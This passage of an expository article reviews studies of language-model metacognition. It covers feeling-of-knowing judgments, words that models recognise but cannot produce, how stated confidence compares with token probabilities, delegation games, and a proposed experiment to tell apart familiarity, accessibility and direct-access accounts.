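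However, that training may simply have damaged the model, since its accuracy on other questions fell from 67.2% to 54.6%. Fu and colleagues ran a fairer test with a gentler method, editing 200 facts directly into the weights. The model's accuracy on those facts rose from 3.5% to 64.0%, while its accuracy on other questions hardly changed. The AUC for the edited facts still fell, but only from 0.594 to 0.553. The judgment evidently doesn't update when the facts change, although how much it deteriorates depends on how the model learned them.

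### Judgments that rise with wrong information

After training Qwen2.5-7B to judge its knowledge better, Fu and colleagues tested whether accessible but wrong information could mislead it, as wrong letters had misled Koriat's participants. They took 1,149 questions that the model had answered wrongly in all 16 attempts. *J* averaged 0.41 when the wrong answers were scattered and 0.81 when the model gave nearly the same wrong answer every time.

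They also put short texts before 1,460 questions, leaving out any text that contained the right answer.

| Text before the question | Average *J* | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 40.8% |
| Unrelated words | 0.18 | 42.4% |
| Related words | 0.67 | 47.8% |
| Correct related sentences | 0.68 | 51.0% |
| Incorrect related sentences | 0.77 | 39.7% |

False sentences on the right topic made the model most confident that it knew the answer, even though they slightly lowered its accuracy. Unrelated words lowered its confidence for no good reason. These are the best signs so far that a model's sense of knowing can depend on how accessible information is rather than on whether the model knows the answer. But the researchers tested only a judgment they had trained the model to make, so a model without that training might respond differently.

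Relevant text can also improve the judgment. On 440 mathematical problems, the judgment's AUC rose from 0.60 when the model was given only the question to 0.91 when it was also given its full reasoning. A judgment made from the question alone may likewise miss facts that a model can recall only by reasoning first.

### Words that a model can recognise but not produce

A model that fails to give an answer may still have it stored. Xia, Zhang and colleagues looked for such cases in *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), using 1,503 English definitions and 903 Chinese ones. Six open models had 21 attempts to name the word for each definition. They failed every time on 15% to 29% of the English words and 57% to 72% of the Chinese words, which the researchers had made harder.

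The models then tried to pick the missing word from four options, shown in four different orders. Among failures with a clear result, the models recognised 11.2 words for every one they didn't in English, and 4.9 in Chinese. But a model can pass this test by working out which option fits the definition. When the researchers replaced the right word with a plausible wrong one, four of the models consistently chose the replacement in 28% to 41% of cases.

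In a stronger test, the models got a hint and tried again. The table shows how many of the missing words they then produced.

| Hint after 21 failures | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None, but 20 more attempts | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The correct hint therefore raised production by about 50 percentage points in English and 30 in Chinese. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times when the correct word was "unilateralism". When it was told that the word began with "u", it answered correctly in all 20 attempts.

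A first letter might help the model retrieve a stored word, or it might help the model search for any word that fits both the letter and the definition. When given hints, the models almost never made up words, which suggests that they were choosing from words they had stored, but Xia and colleagues accept that both explanations predict this. In English, the models also favoured the right word over wrong ones that fitted the definition equally well, but that comparison involved only 44 definitions.

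The effect nearly vanished outside vocabulary. On a set of 300 capitals, chemical elements and two-digit multiplications, the correct first letter or digit recovered only 2.0% of the answers that four models had recognised but failed to produce, compared with 1.3% for a wrong one. By contrast, *On the Tip of the Tongue* found that the first token of the answer corrected between a fifth and a half of errors in 16 models, on English factual questions whose answers were at least two tokens long. A token can be a whole word, so it often reveals more of the answer than a letter does. The two studies also used different kinds of questions, and the first digit of a product is little help in working out the rest.

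*On the Tip of the Tongue* also tested whether a hint does more than narrow the options. The researchers compared the starts of right and wrong answers of the same type, choosing pairs that the model had considered about equally likely. For a question about an Olympic host city, these could be the starts of "Paris" and "London". Four models continued the right start more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases, so they had some information about the answer that they hadn't used. But one model, which the researchers examined further, was usually more confident in its own wrong answer than in either of the two options.

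### What the model computes and what it says

Xia and colleagues also compared signals for predicting which words a model would fail to name. Most came from the model itself, and one came from other models.

| Signal | AUC |
|---|---|
| How much 20 sampled answers vary | 0.73–0.81 |
| Probability the model gives to its own answer being correct | 0.72–0.84 |
| Probe on the model's internal values | 0.58–0.72 |
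| Probability of "yes" when asked if it would recognise the word | 0.52–0.70 |
| Stated confidence from 0 to 100 that it would recognise the word | 0.50–0.59 |
| How often the other five models failed on the same word | 0.86–0.93 |

Stated confidence was close to chance. The question wasn't quite the right one, because recognising a word is easier than producing it. But the probability of "yes" on the same question did somewhat better, so some information was lost when the model turned its judgment into a number. Steyvers and Peters likewise report that studies consistently find token probabilities to be a better guide to accuracy than stated confidence. When a document contradicted what a model knew, stated confidence was also only weakly related to the model's prior knowledge.

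The models did no better when Xia and colleagues let them report that a word was on the tip of their tongue. They were about equally likely to report this for words they could recognise and words they couldn't. The number of reports depended mostly on the model. For the English words, it ranged from 4 for Gemma-3-27B to 1,468 for Mistral-7B.

In the last row of the table, the other models' failures predicted a model's own failures better than any probe did. This complicates the idea that the internal signals are self-knowledge, because much of what a probe detects may be how hard the word is for models in general. Ashuach and colleagues found the same problem with factual questions. An internal signal can help catch errors without showing that a model has privileged access to its memory.

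### Acting on confidence

A model might use its sense of knowing even if it can't express it well. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tested this with two games that don't involve confidence ratings. The models were from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

In the Delegate Game, a model sees how well a teammate has done on similar questions, then decides whether to answer each new question itself or pass it to the teammate, so that the team gets as many right as possible. Ackerman compared these decisions with the model's results on the same questions in an earlier test, controlling for question features such as topic and length. Many models did better than chance, but the highest correlation was about 0.3, where 1 would mean that a model kept exactly the questions it could answer.

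Signs of difficulty in the question often predicted the models' decisions at least as well as their actual knowledge did, and some of those signs were misleading. Several models passed on questions with numerical answers more often than on other questions, even though they were better than average at answering those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet got more questions right with its teammate than either would have alone, and only on two of the four sets of questions.

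Question format may also matter. Ackerman's interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, found that delegating raised accuracy for eight of 11 models on multiple-choice science questions but for only two on short-answer factual questions. It helped several more models when the factual questions listed possible answers. The difference between formats shrank once the analysis adjusted for models that delegated too many or too few questions.

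The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer to a question. The model sees a question it has already answered, without its answer, and is told that the answer was wrong and that it must choose another. To avoid repeating the answer, it has to work out what it would have said. To allow for random changes, Ackerman also ran a version in which the model was told only that its answer had been lost. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. For three OpenAI models, random choice, picking implausible options and adding noise couldn't explain the changes on either set of questions.

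Ackerman found no advantage for facts over reasoning in either game, whereas the probe experiments had shown one. The two results are compatible, because a model's states could contain a small amount of private information about facts that the model doesn't use to decide what to answer.

### An experiment that would decide

Familiarity and accessibility explain most of these results. Direct access has little support so far, since the private signal that probes find could come from familiarity or accessibility instead. A model might recognise names that other models don't, or it might retrieve different information.

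In the test proposed earlier, a model says whether it knows where each invented person was born. This test would distinguish all three accounts if it included a third group of invented people, whom the training texts link to cities they visited but not to a birthplace.

| What the training texts contain | Familiarity predicts | Accessibility predicts | Direct access predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name in hundreds of lists, with no places | "Yes" | "No" | "No" |
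| The name a few times, with the birthplace | "No" | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| The name a few times, with cities the person visited | "No" | "Yes" | "No" |

Researchers would train several copies of the model, each with the names assigned to groups differently, so that a name's spelling could not reveal its group. An untrained copy would serve as the outside observer and should do no better than chance. The researchers would record both the probability of "yes" and the model's stated confidence, to see how much information is lost when the model puts its judgment into words.

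A model could still match the predictions of direct access by silently retrieving the birthplace and checking it. To test for this, researchers could block the attention that carries the city from the name to the end of the question, until the model can no longer produce the city. They would block the same attention for every person in the test. If the model still answered "yes" for people whose birthplace it had learned and "no" for those whose travels it had learned, it would be detecting a stored fact without retrieving it, as Hart proposed. If its answers no longer differed between the two groups, its sense of knowing would depend on retrieving the fact.
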